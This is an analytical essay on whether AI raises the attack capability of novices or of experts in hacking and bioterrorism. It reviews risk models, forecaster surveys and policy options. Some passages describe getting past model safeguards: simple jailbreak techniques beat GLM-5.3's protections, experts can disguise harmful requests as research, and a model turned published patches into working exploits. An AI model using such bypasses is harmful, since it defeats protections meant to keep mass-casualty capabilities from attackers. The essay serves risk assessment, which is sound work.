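| | Attackers | Attempts each per year | Success without AI | Success with AI | Damage per success | Damage added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 3% | $20,000 | $4 million |
| Organised groups | 20 | 10 | 20% | 24% | $5 million | $40 million |

AI triples the amateurs' success rate and raises the groups' rate by only a fifth, but the groups still cause ten times as much additional damage. If AI also increased the number of amateurs tenfold, they would cause $58 million in additional damage, more than the groups. The answer therefore depends heavily on how many people AI would draw into crime.

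That is one of the numbers the experts were least sure about. Nine cybersecurity specialists made estimates for one of the nine models, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. Their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage varied much more than those of the chance of success.

To produce estimates on a larger scale, Murray and colleagues had AI models stand in for experts, and one human specialist checked for implausible answers. The models' estimates of the chance of success were close to the humans', but their estimates of the increases in the other numbers were often much smaller, and the gap grew as the tests got harder. The researchers advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. Their results are stronger evidence that no simple rule fits every attack than they are that any particular group adds the most harm.

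### Do safeguards stop beginners more than experts?

Safeguards on company-run models probably hinder beginners more than experts, although the evidence from trials is thin. In the university hacking competition, people new to using AI for security work ran into at least eight times as many safeguard errors per person as everyone else. They may have made more requests, or cruder ones. The competition was also lawful, so nobody had a criminal purpose to hide.

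Other trials are less clear. Refusals affected half of the AI users in RAND's trial, but that figure combines novices and technical participants. Most of the novices in Zhang's biology study had no apparent trouble with safeguards. Both studies used models that predate Fable's classifiers.

Those classifiers respond to the subject of a request, so in some ways they restrict experts more. Fable originally blocked almost all questions about biology. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced changes that cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable now answers most everyday questions about health or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so a professional biologist without special access loses much more than a beginner.

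Experts are better at hiding a harmful purpose, though. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. It also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. This concern led the company to expand its blocking from a narrow set of weapons questions to a wider range of biology, so its safeguards now cover more of the expert work behind its CB-2 threshold.

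Persistence and money also help people get past safeguards. A state can assign a team to the problem for months, while a beginner who wants quick results may give up. According to Anthropic, outside testers working for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a method that defeated all of Fable 5's safeguards, though the UK's AISI made progress towards one in a brief early test. Anthropic thinks that complete prevention is probably impossible, so it aims to make bypasses slow and expensive enough to catch. It keeps records for 30 days partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

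Vetting keeps out skilled criminals who have no legitimate employer, but a malicious scientist at a respectable institution could pass. Tiered access therefore reduces the number of people who can misuse a model more reliably than it lowers their average skill.

### How long does the lead last?

None of these controls restricts someone who has downloaded an open-weight model. On general tests, *How far behind is open-source AI?* put the best open-weight models 3.4 months behind the best closed ones in mid-2026, and *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, found an average gap of four months.

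The gap in hacking is longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so it matched the best closed models of January or February and had apparently not quite caught up with Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April. But *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, compares the two models because both can build complete attacks by themselves.

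Earlier tests found a slightly shorter gap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that an earlier version, GLM-5.2, was about four months behind closed models on 70 short tasks and up to seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI trusts the second figure less because it comes from fewer tests and because a model may have stalled for lack of planning ability rather than hacking skill. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

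Open-weight models also have weak safeguards. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. Their employer has an interest in this result, but the nonprofit SaferAI also found weak safeguards in GLM-5.2. That model refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

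Z.ai delayed the public release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to give defenders a head start, and let selected security partners use the model first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough time to find some flaws, but many organisations need longer to install the fixes.

Price is unlikely to keep beginners from using AI. In AISI's network tests, a full-length run cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable on those networks, but on short tasks that it could do reliably, it cost $0.28 a task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5.

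These are prices for models that someone else hosts. An attacker who wants complete privacy has to run the model on their own hardware, and the strongest models need expensive servers. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the performance of the best models within about a year of their release. A state or a wealthy gang can therefore use a new open-weight model privately as soon as it appears, while a poor beginner may have to wait several months.

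*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, warns that controls on specialised tools may also weaken, because AI agents could help people modify or build harmful biology tools.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) concludes that it is no longer possible to keep powerful hacking AI away from malicious people, and that organisations should prepare for attacks. Uren is right that restrictions cannot last once comparable models are free to download. But a six-month delay is still useful if defenders use it to find and fix flaws. It is much less useful to a small business without access to the restricted model or staff to act on its findings.

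### Why a larger gain for defenders may not be enough

A defender has to protect every way in, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose a company has 500 machines, and each has a 1% chance of having a weakness an attacker could use to get in. If the weaknesses are independent, the chance that at least one machine is open is over 99%. Suppose also that a beginner without AI has a 10% chance of finding and using such an opening. The company's risk from that beginner is then about 10%.

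Now suppose AI makes the defender ten times better, reducing the chance of a weakness on each machine to 0.1%. There is still a 39% chance that at least one machine is open. If AI also makes the beginner five times better, with a 50% chance of using an opening, the overall risk doubles to about 20%, even though the defender improved by twice as large a factor.

Further improvement would reverse this. If the defender cut the weaknesses by another factor of ten, the chance of any opening would fall to about 5% and the overall risk to 2.4%. A large enough gain protects the company, but a defender can make a lot of progress before seeing the benefit.

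The problem is worse across a whole economy. If AI cut the number of badly protected companies from 2,000 to 200, an attacker who wanted one particular company would be much less likely to find it vulnerable. But a criminal willing to rob anybody would still have 200 victims to choose from, and an AI agent could search for them with little effort. Better security at banks and software companies doesn't protect a local clinic that still uses a weak password.

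The main reply is that defenders can share their work. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, one update can protect all of the browser's users, who number about 200 million. If a single flaw made all 500 machines in the example vulnerable, one fix would protect them all, and attackers would have to find another flaw. This is a good argument for giving the strongest models first to the companies that make widely used software.

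However, a fix protects people only after they install it, and attackers can use the published fix to find the flaw before then. To study this "patch gap" in Firefox, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Opening a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on a user's computer.

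People may also have too little time to install fixes by hand before an attack is ready. Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public, according to Axios. Software companies can publish fixes and send out updates at the same time, but that is harder when anyone can read the code.

An attack program is only part of an attack. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that someone using the Firefox flaw would also have to get people to visit a malicious website. Earlier in the autumn, he argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April, because there was little public evidence of new harm more than a month after GLM-5.3's release.

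Lambert became less confident after a wave of critical flaws was reported in October, along with more hacking. He still largely held his view and expected the transition to be expensive but manageable. More reported flaws can mean that defenders are finding them first, so the number alone does not show which side is ahead. A month or two is also too short to judge, since attackers may stay hidden in a network for longer.

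Shared fixes work best against flaws in common software, which skilled hackers put most effort into finding. They do little about badly configured networks or weak passwords, and the attacker who got into more than 600 network devices needed only those weaknesses. Large defenders could therefore hinder states and professional hackers while leaving many of the easiest targets open to beginners.

Biology has no close equivalent of a software update. A vaccine can protect many people, but it takes time to develop and distribute. SecureBio argues that biological risks favour the attacker because a pathogen can spread by itself. But an attacker has to get materials and do physical work, which gives authorities chances to intervene that they don't have when someone runs a hacking agent. Defenders in biology would have to use a head start to detect threats, control materials and prepare treatments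 before an attack.

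## How does each answer change the number of people capable of catastrophe?

If AI mainly helps novices, the number of people capable of a catastrophic attack could grow about tenfold. If it mainly helps experts, that number would grow much less, but the danger could still rise sharply, because experts start closer to success and may be more likely to try. If only organised groups can succeed, the danger depends mainly on how many such groups there are, rather than on how many individuals have the skills. Most published estimates are about biological weapons, which could kill the most people in a single successful attack.

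### The count, step by step

At each skill level, the number of people capable of the attack is the number who have that skill multiplied by the share of them who could carry it out. The expected number of successful attacks is that result multiplied by the share of capable people who want to cause mass harm, the probability that such a person tries, and the probability that an attempt succeeds.

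Because novices far outnumber experts, they can add more risk even if each is much less likely to succeed. Suppose one person in a million, regardless of training, wants to kill millions of people and will try. Among 300 million Americans, that is 300 people, nearly all of them novices. Among the 200,000 or so Americans with a doctorate in biology, the expected number is 0.2, which means about an 18% chance that there is even one. Dangerous novices outnumber dangerous experts by 1,500 to 1, so they add more risk once their chance of success exceeds 1/1,500 of an expert's. If experts succeed one time in ten, that threshold is one in 15,000.

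The table gives these 300 novices and 0.2 experts some invented chances of success, which combine being capable with succeeding on the day.

| | Novice's chance | Expert's chance | Expected successes by novices | Expected successes by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| AI levels skill | 1 in 1,000 | 15% | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| AI favours experts | 1 in 50,000 | 50% | 0.006 | 0.1 |
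| Only groups can succeed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without AI, experts account for most of the danger, even though there are few of them. Levelling raises the total about 14-fold and makes novices the main threat. When AI favours experts, the total rises about fivefold. It can't rise much further, because even if every expert who tried succeeded, the total would be only 0.2 successes.

In the levelling case, novices would still fail so often that a trial of normal size would probably have no successes and so not detect the change.

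The last row needs a different count. If an attack takes a team with several specialists, a lone person who wants to kill can't do it, however skilled they are. If only one person in a million has the motive, several of them will almost never end up in the same laboratory by chance. Someone has to recruit them, which takes money, an ideology and a willingness to risk exposure. AI could make recruitment easier by replacing some of the specialists.

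### A fuller count

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) contains the most detailed published count by level of skill. The count covers individuals and groups of up to five people who make a known virus and try to start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti compared a baseline with a scenario in which AI enables a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make the virus and helps people plan the attack. The first four rows of the table are Righetti's central estimates, and the last two come from multiplying them.

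| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others with enough money |
|---|---|---|---|
| People worldwide | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory, baseline → with AI | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Of those, could also do the rest in the real world | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, per million people | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
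| Share of the risk, baseline | 70% | 23% | 8% |
| Share of the risk with AI | 18% | 63% | 19% |

In Righetti's simulations, which allow for uncertainty in each estimate, the number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The risk grows sevenfold, less than the elevenfold growth in capable people, because most of the newcomers have no doctorate and Righetti assumes they are less likely to attempt an attack.

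The ranges are wide: with AI, the 90% interval for the annual chance runs from 0.15% to nearly 13%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower estimates, with the chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. The scenario is also hypothetical, and the Active Site trial found no gain of that size with mid-2025 models.

Suppose AI helped only experts, raising the share of PhDs who could make the virus from 20% to 80%. Using the same figures, the number of capable actors would rise by only about 40%, but the risk would triple. A count of capable people can therefore understate the increase in risk if the new ability goes to the people most likely to use it.

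Persistence matters as well as skill. Righetti used past plots, a survey of forecasters, and data on diets and gym membership to estimate that, of the people willing to spend a month on such a project, 32% would last three months and 8% would last a year. If AI cut the work from a year to three months, four times as many people would stay with it long enough to finish, even if none of them became more skilled. Righetti is more cautious, concluding from the same numbers that AI would have to help people a great deal to raise the overall success rate much, because most would give up early.

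### Does intent go with skill?

In the simple example, experts were no more likely than anyone else to want mass killing. Righetti assumed that in a given year a biology PhD is ten times as likely to try as a science graduate, and thirty times as likely as someone with neither qualification. If experts in the simple example were ten times as likely to try, the novices' break-even point would rise from 1/1,500 of an expert's chance to 1/150.

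In Righetti's model, which group poses the most risk without AI depends largely on how likely each group is assumed to be to attempt an attack. People with PhDs account for 70% of the baseline risk, but they would account for only 13% if everyone were equally likely to try. The assumption matters much less in the AI scenario, where most of the risk comes from people without PhDs either way.

We would see skilled perpetrators even if skill and intent were unrelated, because unskilled people who want to make a biological weapon usually fail early and leave little trace. The historical cases that seem to support a link are therefore weak evidence for one. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained scientists among its members. The FBI attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to Bruce Ivins, a US biodefence researcher who died before any trial.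 On Righetti's baseline figures, between two and three people a year would start a biological weapons project, and about 98% of them would have no PhD, yet people with PhDs would still make up most of those who succeed.

The two cases also fit the simple example poorly. The letters killed five people, so they are weak evidence about experts who want to kill millions. Aum did want mass casualties, but it was an organisation, and Righetti cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. It is therefore better evidence for the last row of the simple table, where groups are the threat. Aum also failed several times to make biological weapons before it turned to nerve gas, which shows that trained people with money can fail.

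On the other hand, experts could be less likely than novices to want mass killing if long training teaches restraint, as Schneier suggests it does for doctors and engineers. Nobody has good data on this. Righetti rates the public evidence on how many people would try as low and suggests that national security agencies may have better information.

### Why capability has mostly gone unused

Many people already have much of the skill needed for an attack, but almost none have used it to carry one out. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters. Swiss life scientists quoted in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* similarly noted that many of the tools had been available for years. Warnings that amateurs would soon catch up date back to at least 2003, when an article quoted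 in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* described the home molecular laboratory as "not far off".

The biosecurity practitioners Olvera interviewed thought attackers choose the weapon most likely to achieve their aim. That is nearly always a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack, because biological weapons are slow, hard to aim and liable to harm the attacker's own side. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Al Mauroni asks why a disturbed person would attempt advanced biology when they could buy a rifle. Olvera adds that AI makes the simpler attacks easier too, so it may not change which weapon an attacker prefers.

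This is a good reason to put the chance of trying well below one. It applies less to the few people who want to kill millions, because a rifle can't do that. Biological weapons may become more attractive to them as the biology gets easier.

The lack of attacks is also weaker evidence about intent than it seems, because few people may have been capable of one. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans could misuse the genetic code of a virus. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated that 6,000 to 10,000 of about 100,000 academic biologists had the skill, the equipment and the ability to work out the method. Including industry could raise that to 30,000. Michael Montague, a biosecurity researcher, started with 400,000 to 700,000 people and narrowed them to 40 to 70.

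Montague reached that estimate by assuming that one person in ten has the knowledge, one in ten of those has the equipment, and one in a hundred of those could work for months without supervision. If each fraction were three times larger, the estimate would be 27 times larger, or between 1,100 and 1,900. The two experts mostly disagreed about how hard one laboratory step is and whether colleagues would notice someone working at night. A few judgements like these can change the count by a factor of several hundred.

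If one person in a million wants to kill millions, even Sharkey's highest figure of 30,000 capable people would include only 0.03 such people on average. The absence of such attacks so far is therefore what the simple example predicts. It rules out mass-murderous intent being common among biologists, but we can't use it to tell a rate of one in a million from one in ten million. A million capable people would be a much harsher test. Righetti's model is also consistent with the record. At its baseline risk of 0.15% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in 25 years is under 4%. At the AI scenario's 1% a year, 25 years without one would still be more likely than not.

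### Many failures or a few disasters

Large numbers of novices would also produce many failures, which give the authorities chances to act. Suppose 300 novices each have a 1% chance of success and try one after another. On average, about 99 would fail before the first success. Some would injure themselves, ask a suspicious question or try to buy something that prompts a call to the police. A society that saw dozens of failed attempts would probably tighten its controls long before the hundredth.

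But arrests have to be very common to remove the danger. If 300 attempts each have a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 95%. If the police stopped half of the people who would otherwise have succeeded, that chance would still be 78%. A warning is also useful only if the attempts are spread out. If a new model gave many people the same ability in the same month, there might be little time to learn from the first failures.

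Experts might attempt attacks less often but do more harm when they succeed. In the simple example, suppose an expert's attack killed 1,000 times as many people as a novice's. This would almost offset the novices' greater numbers. Novices would then cause more expected deaths only if their chance of success were more than two-thirds of an expert's, compared with 1/1,500 if their attacks were equally deadly.

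*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites studies of chemical and biological terrorism which found that each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack only about three times less likely. Larger attacks therefore contribute more expected deaths than smaller ones, even though most attacks kill few people. This pattern comes from a small number of events, none of which killed close to a million people, so extending it to catastrophes is speculative. Still, it suggests that counting attacks or attackers without weighing their severity could misidentify which group poses the greatest danger.

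### How many steps the attack takes

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled whether an attack is more likely to come from many weak actors or a few powerful ones. In their model, an attack is a chain of independent steps, and an actor's chance of completing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve. The number of actors falls steeply as power rises, but Sandberg and Nelson found that if an attack happened, the perpetrator would probably be powerful. As the number of steps falls, however, weak actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

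An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there are a million amateurs who each have a 10% chance of completing any given step, and 100 well-resourced groups with a 90% chance. The table shows how many would succeed if they all tried.

| Steps in the attack | Amateurs who succeed | Groups that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 35 |
| 5 | 10 | 59 |
| 4 | 100 | 66 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 73 |

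Removing each step makes the amateurs ten times as successful and the groups only slightly more so. An AI agent that reliably does a step for anyone has the same effect as removing it. Automating a single step, in this case the fifth, could therefore make amateurs the main threat instead of groups.

That depends on the steps being about equally hard. Sandberg and Nelson found that when they are not, the hardest step limits actors most. Suppose an amateur has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of completing one of the four steps, while a group has a 50% chance. The expected number of successful amateurs would fall from 100 to 0.01, while 36 groups would still succeed. Automating the three easier steps would then allow only about ten amateurs in a million to succeed.

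Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that biology does have such a step. He reasons that to cause a global catastrophe, an engineered organism has to be new to defenders and spread by itself. Whether a new organism will spread depends mostly on its environment, so its designer can't calculate the answer and has to test the organism repeatedly, at great expense. Montague estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times as hard as the earlier ones. He concludes that lone attackers and very small groups can't do it, and that better AI won't change this because they lack data about the real world.

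If Montague is right, AI that evens out laboratory skill would add many people who can complete the easy steps but almost none who can cause the worst outcome. However, his figure for the difficulty is argued rather than measured, and it applies to new organisms. Righetti's model is about known viruses, which don't need the testing that new organisms do. Montague replies that known diseases are less dangerous because doctors already understand how they spread and may have vaccines. That is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but an epidemic far short of a global catastrophe could still kill many thousands. Both could be right if individuals can start an epidemic but only well-resourced groups can threaten civilisation.

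### Bostrom's vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers the extreme case in which almost anyone could cause a catastrophe. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Cities would not survive long, because in a large enough population somebody would want to destroy one.

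Bostrom hypothesises that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing highly illegal things, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people have a wide range of motives. Some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act to destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade.

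Of the vulnerabilities Bostrom describes, Type-1 is the most closely related to the number of people capable of catastrophe. In it, mass destruction becomes too easy for individuals or small groups. How easy is too easy depends on how much harm one success does. Civilisation would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, but it probably wouldn't last more than a few years if the same people could produce something that killed billions.

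Bostrom thinks reducing the number of people with apocalyptic motives would help surprisingly little. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, and the number needed to devastate civilisation is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, or 100 and 1,000. Halving them to 500 prevents disaster only if the number needed is between 500 and 1,000, which is one chance in ten. Bostrom himself estimates that halving the number of such people would cut this kind of risk by 5% or 10%.

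In the simple count, by contrast, halving the number of people with intent halves the risk. The difference comes from the expected number of catastrophic attacks. If that number is 0.1, halving it cuts the chance of at least one attack from 9.5% to 4.9%. If it is ten, halving it cuts the chance only from nearly 100% to 99.3%. Efforts to reduce radicalisation would therefore work best while few people are capable of catastrophe, and would be a weak defence after a large increase in their number.

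This reasoning leads Bostrom to preventive policing so effective that almost nobody could prepare a mass killing unseen. He describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones that AI monitors, and calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He barely discusses the dangers of such a system in the paper.

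The economist Robin Hanson criticises that omission in his Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He argues that stronger government brings its own extreme risks, and that people reason badly about policy when they start from unlikely disasters. He also doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive, since nobody had shown him data with that trend. He quotes Sandberg, who had looked for such data and found no strong trend, partly because the most powerful weapons need large support teams.

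That is a fair objection to the claim that the trend already exists. It is weaker against Bostrom, who worries about a sudden jump that past data would not show. AI could also plausibly replace some of the support teams that Sandberg mentions.

### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out how much a change in novices' laboratory skill should change estimates of the risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before they knew the results of the Active Site trial.

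The median forecaster expected 12% of novices to complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI as well. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. The groups were small, so their ranking is uncertain, but it is a reason not to rely only on specialists for the numbers in a count like Righetti's.

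Forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause at least $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning the results, and the median fell to 0.2%. Of those 65, 26 lowered their estimates, nine raised them and 30 left them unchanged.

They also considered a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Under that fivefold uplift, the median risk roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%.

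One explanation for why five times the skill would only double the risk is that most of the risk came from sources that novices' skill doesn't affect. If 0.2 of the original 0.3 percentage points were fixed, and the other 0.1 rose in proportion to novices' success, the risk would be 0.7% after a fivefold increase and 1.2% after a tenfold one. Both are close to what the forecasters gave. Their answers are therefore consistent with novices accounting for about a third of the risk now and most of it after a large uplift. This reading is only a rough guide, because medians from many people need not add up, and some forecasters may have taken novices' success as a sign that experts were gaining too.

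The estimates also cover accidents, such as a laboratory leak, so they do not measure the risk of terrorism alone. Novices who mean no harm could raise the risk of an accident by doing more work with viruses.

The forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a real repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those figures may be too low. They predate the finding by Rodriguez and colleagues that bad advice, which newer models give less often, held many participants back. Parry and colleagues also note that AI benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

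### What each answer implies for policy

Righetti's figures show roughly how the best policy changes with the answer. The table shows how much three kinds of measure would reduce the risk of an epidemic. The last column uses the earlier example in which AI helps only PhDs.

| Measure | Baseline | AI levels skill | AI favours experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve PhDs' chance of success | 35% | 9% | 45% |
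| Halve everyone else's chance of success | 15% | 41% | 5% |
| Halve the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If novices gain most, governments and companies need barriers that work on everyone, because nobody can pick out the dangerous few among millions. Suppose a background check correctly flagged 99% of people with murderous intent and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. Applied to 300 million people, it would flag about 300 people with murderous intent and 3 million without it. Barriers such as safeguards on AI models, checks on customers who buy sensitive materials, and licences for some equipment don't require knowing anyone's intentions, but they mostly burden people who mean no harm. Bostrom suggests another barrier, which is to let a few closely monitored companies provide some biological services so that fewer people own the machines.

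If experts gain most, those barriers are much less effective, because experts often have legitimate access to the materials and can explain why they need them. Vetting becomes more practical, though no more accurate. The same background check applied to 200,000 biologists would wrongly flag about 2,000, few enough for investigators to follow up. Laboratories can also monitor their staff, limit who works alone and make it easy for colleagues to report a concern. AI companies can similarly monitor how approved scientific users behave after they get access.

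Montague goes further and argues that controls on biotechnology tools are mostly a mistake. In his view, groups capable of a global catastrophe could easily get around them, while researchers who would develop defences are slowed down. He would rather intelligence agencies looked for the large, expensive testing programmes such groups would need. His conclusion follows if only well-resourced groups are a serious threat. But if individuals can start epidemics with known viruses, dropping the controls would remove the barrier that affects most of the people in Righetti's count.

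Deterrence is most useful if states gain the most from AI. Governments have territory and power to lose, and there are few enough of them to watch and negotiate with. Bostrom notes that when only a handful of actors can do enormous harm, rare and strange motives are a small worry. The danger comes from incentives that would move ordinary leaders, such as the fear that a rival will strike first, so treaties and inspections that reduce this fear can help a great deal. Deterrence, treaties and inspections don't work on an individual who expects to die in the attack.

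The right policy may also change over time. A dangerous technique is often hard to use at first, and Bostrom argues that screening people who apply to work in the relevant laboratories could delay its spread by several years. If experts gain before novices, vetting should come first, and broad barriers should be ready before the technique becomes easier to use.

The measures in the last row of the table help regardless of who gains most from AI. Early detection of outbreaks, protective equipment and faster vaccines reduce the harm from any attacker, and from accidents and natural epidemics. They take longer to build than a safeguard on a model, but they still work if the estimates of attackers' skill and intent are wrong.
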